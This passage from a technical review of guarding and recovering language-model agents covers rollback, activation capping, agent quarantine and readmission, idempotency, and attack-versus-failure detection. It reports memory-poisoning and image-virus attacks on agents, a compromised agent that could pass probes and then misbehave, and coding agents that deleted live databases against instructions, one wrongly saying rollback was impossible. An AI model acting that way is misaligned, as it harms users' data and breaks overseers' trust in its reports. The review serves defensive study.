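SafeHarness had the lowest rate of unsafe runs for every type of agent, but at least a quarter of runs were still unsafe. Adding a few lines of safety policy to the prompt achieved between a third and 70% of SafeHarness's reduction in unsafe runs. With the policy, the agent with a critic also completed more attacked tasks safely. When there was no attack, SafeHarness reduced the share of tasks that agent completed from 81.5% to 69.5%.

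These results combine rollback with filtering and blocking, so it is hard to tell how much rollback contributed. They also provide little evidence about regaining permissions, because the single agent's runs lasted at most five steps, and an agent that lost a level had almost no chance to complete the five safe steps it needed to regain it. GPT-4o-mini both judged actions inside the harness and graded the finished runs, so the grader may have missed the same unsafe actions as the harness.

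Attacks on memory remained difficult to defend against. When the attacker inserted a fake conversation in which the user had approved dangerous actions, the agent that stores skills behaved unsafely in 56.0% of runs with SafeHarness and 71.8% without it. The fake conversation was in memory before the agent's first step, so there may have been no clean checkpoint to restore.

### Limiting activations inside the model

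A guardian with access to the model's internal computations can correct a deviation without discarding any text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, did this by changing activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Developers train models to act as a helpful assistant by default, but they can also play many other characters. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. The assistant axis is the direction from the average of these role activations to the default assistant's activations.

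Their method, activation capping, prevents the model's position on this axis from falling below a set minimum. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer of the model, *v* is the axis direction (scaled to length 1) and *τ* is the minimum, the correction is

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position on the axis. If *τ* is 10 and the position is 7, the correction adds 3*v* and raises the position to 10. If the position is 12, nothing changes.

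The best setting applied capping at eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. It reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character. Scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Without capping, such prompts had worked 65% to 89% of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after a cut of that size. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum using these same tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

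Models also drifted without any attack. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant persona when discussing coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. How close they were to the persona depended mostly on the user's latest message. A model that has drifted may therefore return by itself when the user asks for something ordinary, which would make clearing the conversation unnecessary.

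A role's distance from the assistant role is an imperfect sign of harm. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A cap that restrains the demon will also restrain the angel, and none of the four benchmarks tests whether users can still get harmless role-play. The cap also has to stay on, because the hostile prompt remains in the conversation.

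### Withdrawing a model version

In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after an update released on 25 April made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's follow-up account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, which quickly reduced much of the problem but left the retrained weights in place. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

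None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so people had to notice the problem. The other tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The rollback also withdrew any improvements in the update, for every user at once. It did not change saved conversations, so if a user continued one from that weekend, the restored model would receive the flattering answers as its own earlier replies.

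### Group membership and the bus guardian

An agent in a group is harder to restore than one that works alone, because the others may have relied on its output or begun ignoring it. Engineers of car and aircraft electronics have dealt with part of this problem in time-triggered networks. In the Time-Triggered Protocol, which Hermann Kopetz and colleagues in Vienna developed, each computer on the network (a node) sends messages in its own slot of a fixed, repeating schedule. The schedule determines how long the other nodes wait for a message, and if a node's slot passes without a valid one, they treat that node as failed.

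Each node keeps a membership list of the nodes it classifies as working. A node's list affects the checksum of every message it sends, so a receiver with a different list rejects the message. Before sending, each node counts the messages it has accepted and rejected over the past round, and it stops sending unless it has accepted more than it has rejected. This prevents the network from splitting into two groups that both continue to operate.

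A faulty node could still disrupt the schedule by transmitting all the time, which engineers call the "babbling idiot" failure. A bus guardian, a separate device that stores the schedule, prevents this by connecting the node's transmitter to the network only during the node's own slot. The guardian needs its own clock, since otherwise one fault could give both it and the node the wrong time.

A correct node can lose its place in several ways. If the guardian's own clock is wrong, it may block a healthy node during its proper slot, which is one reason such networks have two channels. The membership rule can also expel the wrong node. Suppose seven nodes, A to G, send in that order, and A has a weak transmitter whose signal is only just acceptable:

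1. B, C, D and E accept A's message, but F and G reject it and remove A from their lists.
2. B sends a message with A still on its list. F and G have different lists, so they reject B's message too. The same happens with C, D and E.
3. When F's turn comes, it has accepted one message in the past round, from G, and rejected five. It stops sending.
4. G has rejected five and accepted none, so it also stops.

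A network that expels nodes by majority can remove two healthy nodes and keep a faulty one if the other nodes disagree about whether to accept the faulty node's signal. In a star-shaped network, a guardian at the hub can prevent this by regenerating the signal before passing it on, so that the other nodes either all accept it or all reject it. A group of AI agents that expels members by majority could make a similar mistake.

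A restarted node rejoins by first listening for a message that contains the current time, the position in the schedule and the membership list. It copies these and then sends a message in its own slot. The other nodes put it back on their membership lists once they receive a correct message from it. A correct message shows that the node can communicate, but it is little evidence that the node's data are right.

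### Readmitting agents after gray failures

Language-model agents can send punctual, well-formed messages that contain bad answers. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "gray failure" for a sustained decline in an agent that still responds normally. In this system, neighbouring agents score each piece of work from 0 to 1. If the score is too low, they replace the work before anyone uses it.

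The system then compares each agent with its healthy neighbours on the same kind of task. Its measure of decline is

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / max(*s*, 0.10),

where *x* is how far the agent's last eight scores fell below its neighbours' scores on average, *m* is the median of that same quantity among healthy neighbours, and *s* measures how much healthy neighbours differ from one another. If *x* = 0.35, *m* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.05, then *z* = 3.3. If healthy agents vary more, with *s* = 0.20, the same agent has a *z* of only 1.65.

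When an agent's value is 1.2 or above, the system puts it on a watch list, and two reviewers check all its work. After two consecutive values of 2 or more, the system isolates the agent. An isolated agent gets no ordinary work with which to show that it has recovered, so the system makes it eligible for a probe after every ten tasks. In a probe, a neighbour sends the agent a real piece of work, and two reviewers check the result. One value below 2 returns the agent to the watch list, and a later value below 1.2 restores its normal status.

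Chen and colleagues tested this with six agents on mathematics problems. They switched two of the agents to a much weaker model and later switched them back. The system isolated the two agents after an average of 8 and 12.4 tasks and kept them isolated until they recovered. Readmitting them took 46 and 45 tasks. Readmission was slower partly because probes are infrequent, and probably also because poor scores from before the repair still counted towards the average.

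In a separate comparison on reasoning tasks, this method isolated both weakened agents and none of the four healthy ones with both pairs of models. For one pair, a fixed score threshold isolated all four healthy agents. But comparing an agent with its neighbours works only if most of them are healthy. If a bad update like GPT-4o's reached every agent at once, none would fall behind the others. The weakened agents were also not trying to deceive anyone. A compromised agent could do well on probes and then misbehave after readmission.

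### Cowpox

An attack that spreads between agents can undo repairs to individual agents. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that chat in pairs about images. In each round, half of the agents each send an image and a question to an agent in the other half. A retrieval model selects the image from the sender's album that best fits the recent chat. An attacker can alter an image so that it scores very highly in retrieval and also makes the agents produce malicious text. That text enters the chat history, which makes the agents more likely to select the same image again.

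If *r* is the share of infected agents, *β* the probability that an infected questioner infects its partner, and *γ* the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round, the infection spreads according to

d*r*/d*t* = *βr*(1 − *r*)/2 − *γr*.

If *β* is greater than 2*γ*, the infected share settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. Otherwise the infection dies out. For example, if *β* = 0.8 and a guardian cleans each infected agent with probability *γ* = 0.1 per round, 75% of the agents remain infected. To eliminate the infection, the guardian would have to clean more than 40% of the infected agents every round.

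Cowpox spreads a cure the same way the virus spreads. The defender controls only a few agents. When one of them receives a suspicious image, a language model checks the resulting text for malicious content. If it finds any, the agent makes a cure image, either by altering the virus image or by starting from a harmless one. The agent adjusts this image until it scores slightly higher than the virus when the recent chat contains the malicious text. Infected agents then select the cure, produce normal text and pass the cure on. Healthy agents that receive the cure are immune as long as it stays in their albums.

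Wu and colleagues prove that the infection eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the virus converts cured ones. To simplify the proof, they assume agents keep an unlimited chat history, though agents in their experiments kept only three exchanges. The attacker could also respond with a new virus that scores higher than the cure. Recovered agents still have an image in their albums designed to manipulate their retrieval, so a guardian that compares them with a clean baseline should still report a deviation.

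Other designs repair agents according to their part in the attack. *INFA-Guard* (2026) replaces attacking agents with copies of the benign agent that seems least likely to be an attacker, and removes malicious content from the replies of agents that were merely infected. The copy includes the benign agent's role, so a group could end up with two testers and no coder. *PropGuard* (2026) finds the agent where the contamination began, repairs its state, has it write a new response, and replays the later steps with that response. During the repair, it treats the other agents' messages only as reference material, since they may be contaminated too.

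Saleh, Donta and colleagues (2026), in *Bio-inspired Agentic Self-healing Framework for Resilient Distributed Computing Continuum Systems*, based a four-stage repair process on the way wounds heal. It uses language-model agents to repair networks of ordinary computers:

- In place of clotting, the agents move a failed computer's services to stable neighbours.
- In place of inflammation, they examine logs to find the cause.
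- In place of tissue growth, they create smaller agents that work out a repair and set up new connections.
- In place of the final strengthening of the tissue, they share what they have learned with the rest of the network.

The system recovered from faults in public datasets within tens of seconds, but Saleh and colleagues did not compare it with any other method. The system's last stage helps the network handle the next fault, but does not test whether the repaired computer is ready to return.

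### What to test before readmission

SafeHarness relies on a run of good behaviour, which is weak evidence when it is short. A compromised agent that misbehaves on 10% of its steps has a 59% chance of completing five safe steps in a row. With 95% confidence, five safe steps rule out only misbehaviour rates above 45%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 safe steps in a row. These calculations assume that steps are independent, but an agent that misbehaves only when it sees a particular customer's name could pass any number of steps without that name.

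More specific tests can provide better evidence with fewer steps. Before readmitting the shop's agent after the incident with the supplier's page, a guardian could check that:

- its instructions, permissions and tools match the approved baseline;
- it ignores the hidden instruction when it reads a copy of the page in an isolated test environment;
- it can still handle ordinary refunds, including some it used to get right;
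- it knows which refunds have gone out since the checkpoint, so that it does not repeat them;
- its old passwords and access keys no longer work, if an intruder might have copied them.

Agents or programs that depend on the agent could supply some of these tests. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes one such proposal, LLM-as-Code, in which a new version of a generated function replaces the old one only after passing the calling program's tests. Permissions can then return in stages. Each stage needs its own test, because an agent without network access cannot show that it uses the network safely. MeshHeal's probes are a useful model, because the agent does real work and reviewers can replace a bad result before anyone uses it.

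Even an agent that passes can bring problems back. Its memory may still include a summary of a hostile page, and a replacement agent can inherit the same error through Banu's handover summary. Messages that arrived during quarantine may still be in its queue, including the one that caused the failure. Other agents may have saved its earlier false claims and may repeat them to the agent when it returns. A guardian therefore has to search the group's shared records for material that came from the agent before the repair, and remove it or mark it as unreliable.

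## What does a rollback fail to restore?

A rollback returns only some things to an earlier state. The agent's saved notes revert to the checkpoint, but its emails stay sent and customers keep their refunds. Parts of the agent that the checkpoint left out may also keep their current state. Even if the harness restores every saved file perfectly, the agent can therefore end up working from a combination of old and new state that never existed before.

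Few designs include any rollback. Ding and colleagues found rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they coded. That count includes reverting a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task and, most rarely, undoing an outside effect such as a payment. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it took.

### The recovery boundary

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, model an agent system as a set of parts that change separately, such as the conversation, the working files and any running programs. A checkpoint saves some of these parts, and that choice sets the recovery boundary. After a rollback, the agent resumes with:

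- the parts inside the boundary as they were when the harness saved the checkpoint;
- the parts outside it in their latest state, or in an older or blank state if they had to restart;
- the outside world as it is now.

Suppose the online shop's harness saves only the agent's notes at 10:00 and rolls back at 11:00. The agent resumes with its 10:00 notes, but the rollback doesn't undo its 10:40 edit to a spreadsheet or the refund a customer received at 10:50.

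A rollback can restore only what was saved, and products save different things. LangGraph and CrewAI, which developers use to build agents, save the conversation and the task's progress but not the working files. Hermes and Cline, two agents that edit files and run commands, save the project's files, though Hermes leaves out any file larger than 10 MB. E2B runs agents on isolated virtual computers and saves a computer's whole file system and memory, including running programs. Saving more takes more time and storage, and even E2B doesn't save anything on other people's systems.

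### Five ways a correct restore can go wrong

Wu and colleagues identify five failure modes. None of them requires a damaged checkpoint or an attacker:

1. Missing state. An agent checks a configuration file and records that it is valid. The checkpoint includes the record but not the file. After a crash, the harness rebuilds the file from its original template, and the agent deploys a version that nobody has checked.
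2. Inconsistent state. An agent fixes a bug, runs the tests and notes that they passed. A rollback then restores the conversation from after the tests but the files from before the fix, so the agent submits the faulty version. Cline lets users restore the files and the task history separately, which can produce exactly this combination.
3. Changed outside conditions. A checkpoint includes a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company. A later rollback brings back the old list, and the agent sends documents to a former employee.
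4. Different replay. Before a release, an agent runs a random sample of the available tests, and one of them finds a defect. The agent crashes before it records the result. After the rollback it draws a different sample, which misses the defect, and releases the software.
5. Unrecorded external effects. An agent asks a cloud service for a new access key and crashes before it writes down the key's identifier. The restored agent asks again and gets a second key. The first one still works, but the agent has no record of it.

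Changed conditions are easy to miss because agents often write notes whose meaning depends on when somebody reads them. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 time-dependent references in the runs they studied, including 222 uses of "now". If a note says that a customer's return window is open now, it will be false when a rollback restores it three weeks later, after the window has closed. A note that gives the closing date would still be correct.

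An attacker can also cause these mismatches deliberately. In tests on Hermes, Cline and LangGraph, Wu and colleagues got agents to release malicious code that had not passed a check, forward mail from the wrong mailbox, and pay twice on one approval. The attacks succeeded even though the checkpoints were genuine and the recovery software worked as designed.

### How common the five modes are

To measure how often the modes occur, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five products, or 1,735 executions in all. The tasks involved command-line work, databases and a simulated household. In each execution they picked one checkpoint at random, restored it with the product's own recovery feature, and repeated the later steps where necessary. These are the shares of executions in which each mode appeared:

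| Product | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed conditions | Different replay | Unrecorded effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| All five | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

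E2B had no missing or inconsistent state because it saves files and memory at the same moment. Hermes and Cline save more than LangGraph and CrewAI do, but they can restore the files and the conversation to different moments. Saving more state therefore helps only if the harness also restores all of it to the same moment.

Unrecorded effects were rare mainly because most of the tasks changed only local files, databases or simulated environments, and few produced a lasting effect on an outside service. An agent that mostly sends refunds and emails would have far more opportunities to cause unrecorded effects.

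Wu and colleagues counted a mismatch if it involved something that could change the task's outcome, whether or not it did, so the percentages don't measure how often actual harm occurred. For example, a replay that produced a different but equally good program might count as a failure.

### When the agent repeats its mistake

Even without these mismatches, a rollback may not help, because the restored agent can repeat its mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

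In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A rollback would stop the waiting but would not restore the account's original name. The agent might also rename the account again unless somebody told it to search the staff directory.

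The first error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the failure typically became visible 67% of the run later. A guardian that waits for the visible failure must therefore restore an old checkpoint, which discards most of the work. These figures are approximate because a language model annotated the runs. Nobody restored the runs to test whether they would then have succeeded.

### A refund paid twice

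Suppose the shop's agent has approval to refund $60 for a faulty kettle:

| Time | Event | Refund in the agent's records | Money the customer has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The harness saves a checkpoint | Approved, not paid | $0 |
| 10:01 | The agent requests the refund, and the payment service pays it | Approved, not paid | $60 |
| 10:02 | The agent asks for a receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes | Approved, not paid | $60 |
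| 10:03 | The harness restores the checkpoint | Approved, not paid | $60 |
| 10:04 | The agent requests the refund again | Approved, not paid | $120 |

If the agent crashes between requesting the refund and recording it as paid, the record is wrong whichever step comes first. When the agent records the refund first, the restored agent skips the request and the customer gets nothing.

Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, both with the action before its record and with the record before the action. In every run they caused a failure between the two steps, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. They counted a workflow as wrong if it repeated an action that had already happened or skipped one that had not. Of the 96 workflows, 90 went wrong when the action came first and 93 when the record came first.

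Crashes between a payment and its record would be much rarer in everyday use. If an agent makes 200 payments a day, takes one second to record each, and crashes once a day at a random moment, a crash will fall in that gap about once every 14 months. But crashes are not entirely random. In the example, the refund led the agent to request a receipt, and that request crashed it. The same thing would happen again if the receipt service stayed broken.

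### Idempotency keys

Payment services often guard against duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The service carries out the first request with a given key, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the earlier result without paying again.

A service can detect a repeated request by its reference number if a restarted program sends the same number, but a language model may make up a new one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated bank. In its example, an agent transfers $500, crashes, returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and generates a different reference number, so the bank pays another $500. All ten trials with a restore produced duplicate transactions, and none of the ten without a restore did. The trials used only one model, Qwen3-32B, so the exact rate may not apply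 to others.

Setting the model to always choose its most probable next word does not reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output. It is safer for the harness to create the key, either before it saves the checkpoint or from facts that will not change. The shop could build the key from the ticket number and the refund's number on that ticket, such as "ticket 481, refund 1". The restored agent would then send the same key even if it worded the rest of the request differently.

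The harness has to choose carefully which facts go into the key. If the key includes only the ticket number, the payment service will ignore a legitimate second refund on the same ticket. If it also includes the amount, a restored agent that requests $59.99 instead of $60 will get a new key, and the customer will get both payments. The service also has to support keys and store them long enough. Many services that agents use, including ordinary email, don't support them.

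### Effect logs and ACRFence

For services without keys, the harness can keep an effect log, a record of outside actions that rollbacks don't change. It writes one entry before each action and another afterwards. If it restarts and finds the first entry without the second, it queries the service to check whether the action took place. The shop's harness could look up the refund before the agent tries again. This works only if the service can reliably report whether the action took place.

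ACRFence, the design that Zheng and colleagues propose, places such a log between the agent and its tools. After a restore, a second language model compares each new tool call with the logged ones. It ignores details that normally vary between attempts, such as reference numbers and timestamps, and looks at those that show what the agent intends, such as the recipient and the amount. There are three possible outcomes:

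- If the new call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without repeating the action.
- If the call differs in substance, such as paying a different person, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch of work.
- If the call uses a single-use approval that the agent has already spent, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

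A rollback can put used approvals back in the agent's memory, so services need to check whether an approval has already been used. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted the reused ones both times. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected them.

Zheng and colleagues did not build ACRFence, so nobody knows how often its second model would be wrong. That model could mistake a new request for an old one. If a customer sent back two identical kettles and the agent had refunded only the first before a restore, ACRFence might return the result of the first refund when the agent tried to issue the second.

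Many agent frameworks need some protection of this kind. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or stale tool actions in 12 of them, including duplicate emails from CrewAI and duplicate charges in the automation tool n8n. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

### Compensating actions

If a duplicate has already gone through, the agent can try to cancel it with a compensating action. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic form of this called a saga, which divides a long task into steps and pairs each step with another that counteracts it. If a travel agent's program books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car, it might cancel the hotel and then the flight.

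A compensating action leaves effects that a true undo would remove. If an agent cancels a flight it booked by mistake, the airline may keep a fee and may already have turned away another passenger. If a shop charges a customer $60 to recover a duplicate refund, the customer may have spent the money or may dispute the charge. The compensating action can also fail, which leaves the harness with another incomplete task to track.

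Compensation also depends on knowing what happened. The agent with two access keys can't cancel the first if no record contains that key's identifier. An effect log is therefore useful even when the actions are easy to reverse.

### What frameworks promise about resuming

Frameworks offer different guarantees about whether a restored run repeats completed work, according to a comparison of their documentation in *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026). CrewAI's developers say that a restored run does not repeat it. The developers of LlamaIndex Workflows tell users to make any work before a pause safe to repeat. LangGraph saves the results of completed tasks and reuses them. A developer who moves a payment program from one framework to another could therefore introduce duplicate payments without any error message.

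Khan proposes a "resume contract" of six properties that a developer could test:

- The agent continues from the last recorded point.
- Each outside action takes effect at most once, unless the caller has asked for a separate branch.
- If the caller deliberately starts a new branch with a different answer, that branch uses the new answer.
- The framework rejects a malformed checkpoint instead of saving it.
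- A resumed run can use each approval only once.
- Two recoveries from the same saved state make the same decisions about what to repeat.

Khan tested five frameworks, and no two behaved alike. CrewAI repeated completed actions, although its developers had promised it would not. LangGraph repeated completed work after a crash but not after a pause. Once one process had resumed and finished a run paused for approval, resuming it again had no effect. But when several processes resumed it at the same moment, the approved action usually ran once for each of them. Khan fixed this with a gate that lets only one process claim the approval in shared storage. Khan works alone and had not released the test code at the time of the paper, so others could not yet check these results.

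Part of the problem is that a request to resume may not show whether it is a repeat or a call for a new branch. Suppose a manager's approval of the kettle refund reaches the harness twice. The second copy may be a network error, in which case the harness should ignore it, or the manager may want to run the task again on a new branch. Khan proves that if the two messages are identical, no rule can handle both cases correctly, and a rule that decides at random will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The request therefore has to carry a mark that distinguishes the two. Even with such a mark, Khan advises using an idempotency key for actions that must never happen twice.

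### Reversibility classes

A harness can avoid some of these problems by checking, before an action, whether anyone could undo it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each:

| Class | Meaning | Example for the shop's agent | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Looking up a price | Act |
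| R1 | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action can compensate at a known, limited cost | Placing an order with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or act within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can access the order system | Ask each time |
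| R4 | Nobody can undo it or compensate for it | Emailing the customer list to a stranger | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if somebody has saved the complete earlier state, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or used the changed version. A backup of the customer list therefore doesn't make the email reversible.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. They put 333 in R0 (changes nothing) and 115 in R4 (irreversible), but only 18 in R2. They therefore classed more than half of the tools that change anything as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI system, only 75 of his ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were higher.

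Their experiments also show that an apparently perfect restore can destroy someone else's work. An agent edited a file, and then a person edited a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the person's edit in all four test files. A program that compared and merged the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the program left the file unchanged, so a person would have to resolve the conflict. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a guardian that compared it with the baseline would have reported success.

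The right class can also depend on details that aren't clear from the tool's name. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In Git, a system for tracking versions of code, the documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) worked in ordinary cases. But if the commit completed a merge of two versions, the undo restored the files and lost the record that a merge was in progress.

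Asking for approval also interrupts the agent. Waghmare and Sufi applied their main policy to recordings of 1,209 runs without attacks and found it would have required approval 1,904 times. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without needing approval. The classes also do not measure severity. A mistaken order that can be cancelled for a small fee is in R2 whether it is for one kettle or 10,000.

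### Three database deletions

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his project's live database, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating development databases from live ones. Testing a restore, preferably before an emergency, is more reliable than asking an agent what a rollback can restore.

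At PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, an AI agent deleted the storage volume, a kind of virtual disk, that held the backups. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, which relies on founder Jer Crane's account, the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting the volume, which was hosted by Railway, because it assumed the volume belonged only to a test environment.

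The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it also allowed deletions. A single call, with no request for confirmation, deleted the live database in nine seconds. The call also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Crane later said the data had been recovered.

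More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On the scale above, the deletion was therefore R3 at best, even though PocketOS had backups. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. The agent's written confession got much of the press attention, but it is weaker evidence than the record of the call, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

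In July 2026 another agent, running Claude Opus 5, destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test copy. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the backups saved only part of the data.

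## Can a guardian tell a benign failure from an attack?

None of the three database deletions was an attack, but an intruder controlling the agent at PocketOS could have made exactly the same call. A guardian would have had good reason to block the call in either case, but its next step should depend on the cause.

### Why the two need different responses

| | After a benign failure | After an attack |
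|---|---|---|
| The agent | Retry the task, perhaps from a checkpoint | Cut the agent off from other systems |
| Its current state | Discard whatever is faulty | Save a copy as evidence before changing anything |
| Passwords and access keys | Keep them | Replace them |
| The cause | Repair the tool, note or instruction | Close the route that the intruder used |
| Other agents | Let them carry on | Check them for the same intrusion |

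If a guardian treats an attack as a fault, retrying gives the intruder another attempt, and the reset may delete the evidence of how the intruder got in. *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Barbeau, Carle and colleagues, 2019) adds that an attacker can make healthy equipment appear faulty by forging its readings, in which case repairing it does not help. If a guardian treats a fault as an attack, the agent may be out of service for hours while people replace keys that were not stolen.

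Operators of factories and water systems have the same problem. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, interviewed 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers. Eighteen said that they had no method for telling attacks from faults, or knew of no reliable one. Plants usually keep running while maintenance staff deal with an ordinary fault, whereas a suspected attack can shut a plant down for hours. Engineers may also stop using a detector that repeatedly misclassifies attacks as faults.

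### When no detector can separate them

A detector has only its observations to work with, such as files, tool calls and messages. Suppose that some set of observations *x* is equally likely after an attack and after a benign failure. Bayes' rule gives the odds of an attack once the guardian has observed *x*:

P(attack | *x*) / P(failure | *x*) = [P(*x* | attack) / P(*x* | failure)] × [P(attack) / P(failure)].

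The first fraction on the right is 1, so the observation does not change the odds. If a benign failure was 50 times as likely as an attack before the observation, it is still 50 times as likely after it. To tell the two apart, the guardian needs a different kind of observation. A larger model or more training data would not help, because any program treats identical inputs identically.

Partial overlap between attacks and benign failures also limits how many attacks a detector can catch. Suppose 30% of attacks leave traces that benign failures never leave, and the other 70% look just like benign failures. A detector that wrongly labels 5% of benign failures as attacks can then catch at most 30% + 70% × 5% = 33.5% of attacks.

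Attackers can deliberately make an attack look like a benign failure. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of failures in machines such as drones and cars, notes that attackers have shaped false sensor signals to resemble ordinary noise. With language-model agents, attacks and benign failures often look alike even without such effort, because a hostile instruction works by making the model do the wrong thing, and models also do wrong things without one. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore groups faulty and adversarial agents together and assumes that the other agents cannot distinguish them.

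### How rare attacks distort the alarms

In 1999 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson pointed out that because attacks are rare, the usefulness of an intrusion detector depends mainly on how seldom it raises false alarms. Benign failures make the problem worse, because they are more common than attacks and more likely than normal sessions to trigger an alarm. Here is an invented example with 10,000 agent sessions:

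| Type of session | Sessions | Share that trigger an alarm | Alarms | Share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 24% |
| Benign failure | 500 | 4% | 20 | 51% |
| Normal | 9,490 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 24% |
| Total | 10,000 | | 39 | |

This detector catches nearly every attack and flags only one normal session in 1,000, but about three-quarters of its alarms do not come from attacks. If it caught every attack, the share of alarms that come from attacks would rise only to 25%. Halving its alarm rate on benign failures would raise that share to 33%.

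A detector's reported accuracy also depends on how its developers count benign failures. Menahem, Nakibly and Elovici (2013), in *ACTIDS*, built a detector that sends test messages through a computer network and looks for unusual delays or losses. Equipment failures also set it off, but they argue that these alarms should not count as false because the operator has to deal with the failures anyway. By that standard, 76% of the alarms in the example are correct. That figure is fair if each alarm calls an engineer, but if each alarm leads to isolation, the guardian isolates the wrong agent 76% of the time.

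### When to isolate

Isolation, like a cheap restart, can still be the right choice when most alarms are wrong. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm comes from an attack. Let *L_f* be the loss from isolating an agent that nobody has attacked, and *L_a* the loss from failing to isolate one that somebody has. Isolating the agent has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L_f*, and leaving it connected has an expected loss of *pL_a*. Isolation is therefore better when *pL_a* > (1 − *p*)*L_f*, or

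*p* > *L_f* / (*L_f* + *L_a*).

If a wrong isolation does 1 unit of harm and a missed attack does 20, the guardian should isolate the agent when the probability of an attack is above 1/21, or 4.8%. The probability in the example is 24%, so the guardian should isolate the agent after every alarm. Over the 39 alarms, wrong isolations would do about 29.5 units of harm, while ignoring every alarm would do 190.

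The answer depends on figures that are hard to know in advance. If only one session in 10,000 is an attack, 3% of alarms come from attacks, and the guardian should not isolate on an alarm alone. It also should not do so in the original example if a wrong isolation causes a loss of 10 units, which raises the threshold to 33%. Easy restarts reduce *L_f* only if the agent can return quickly, and someone usually has to investigate a suspected attack first.

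### The McAfee update of 2010

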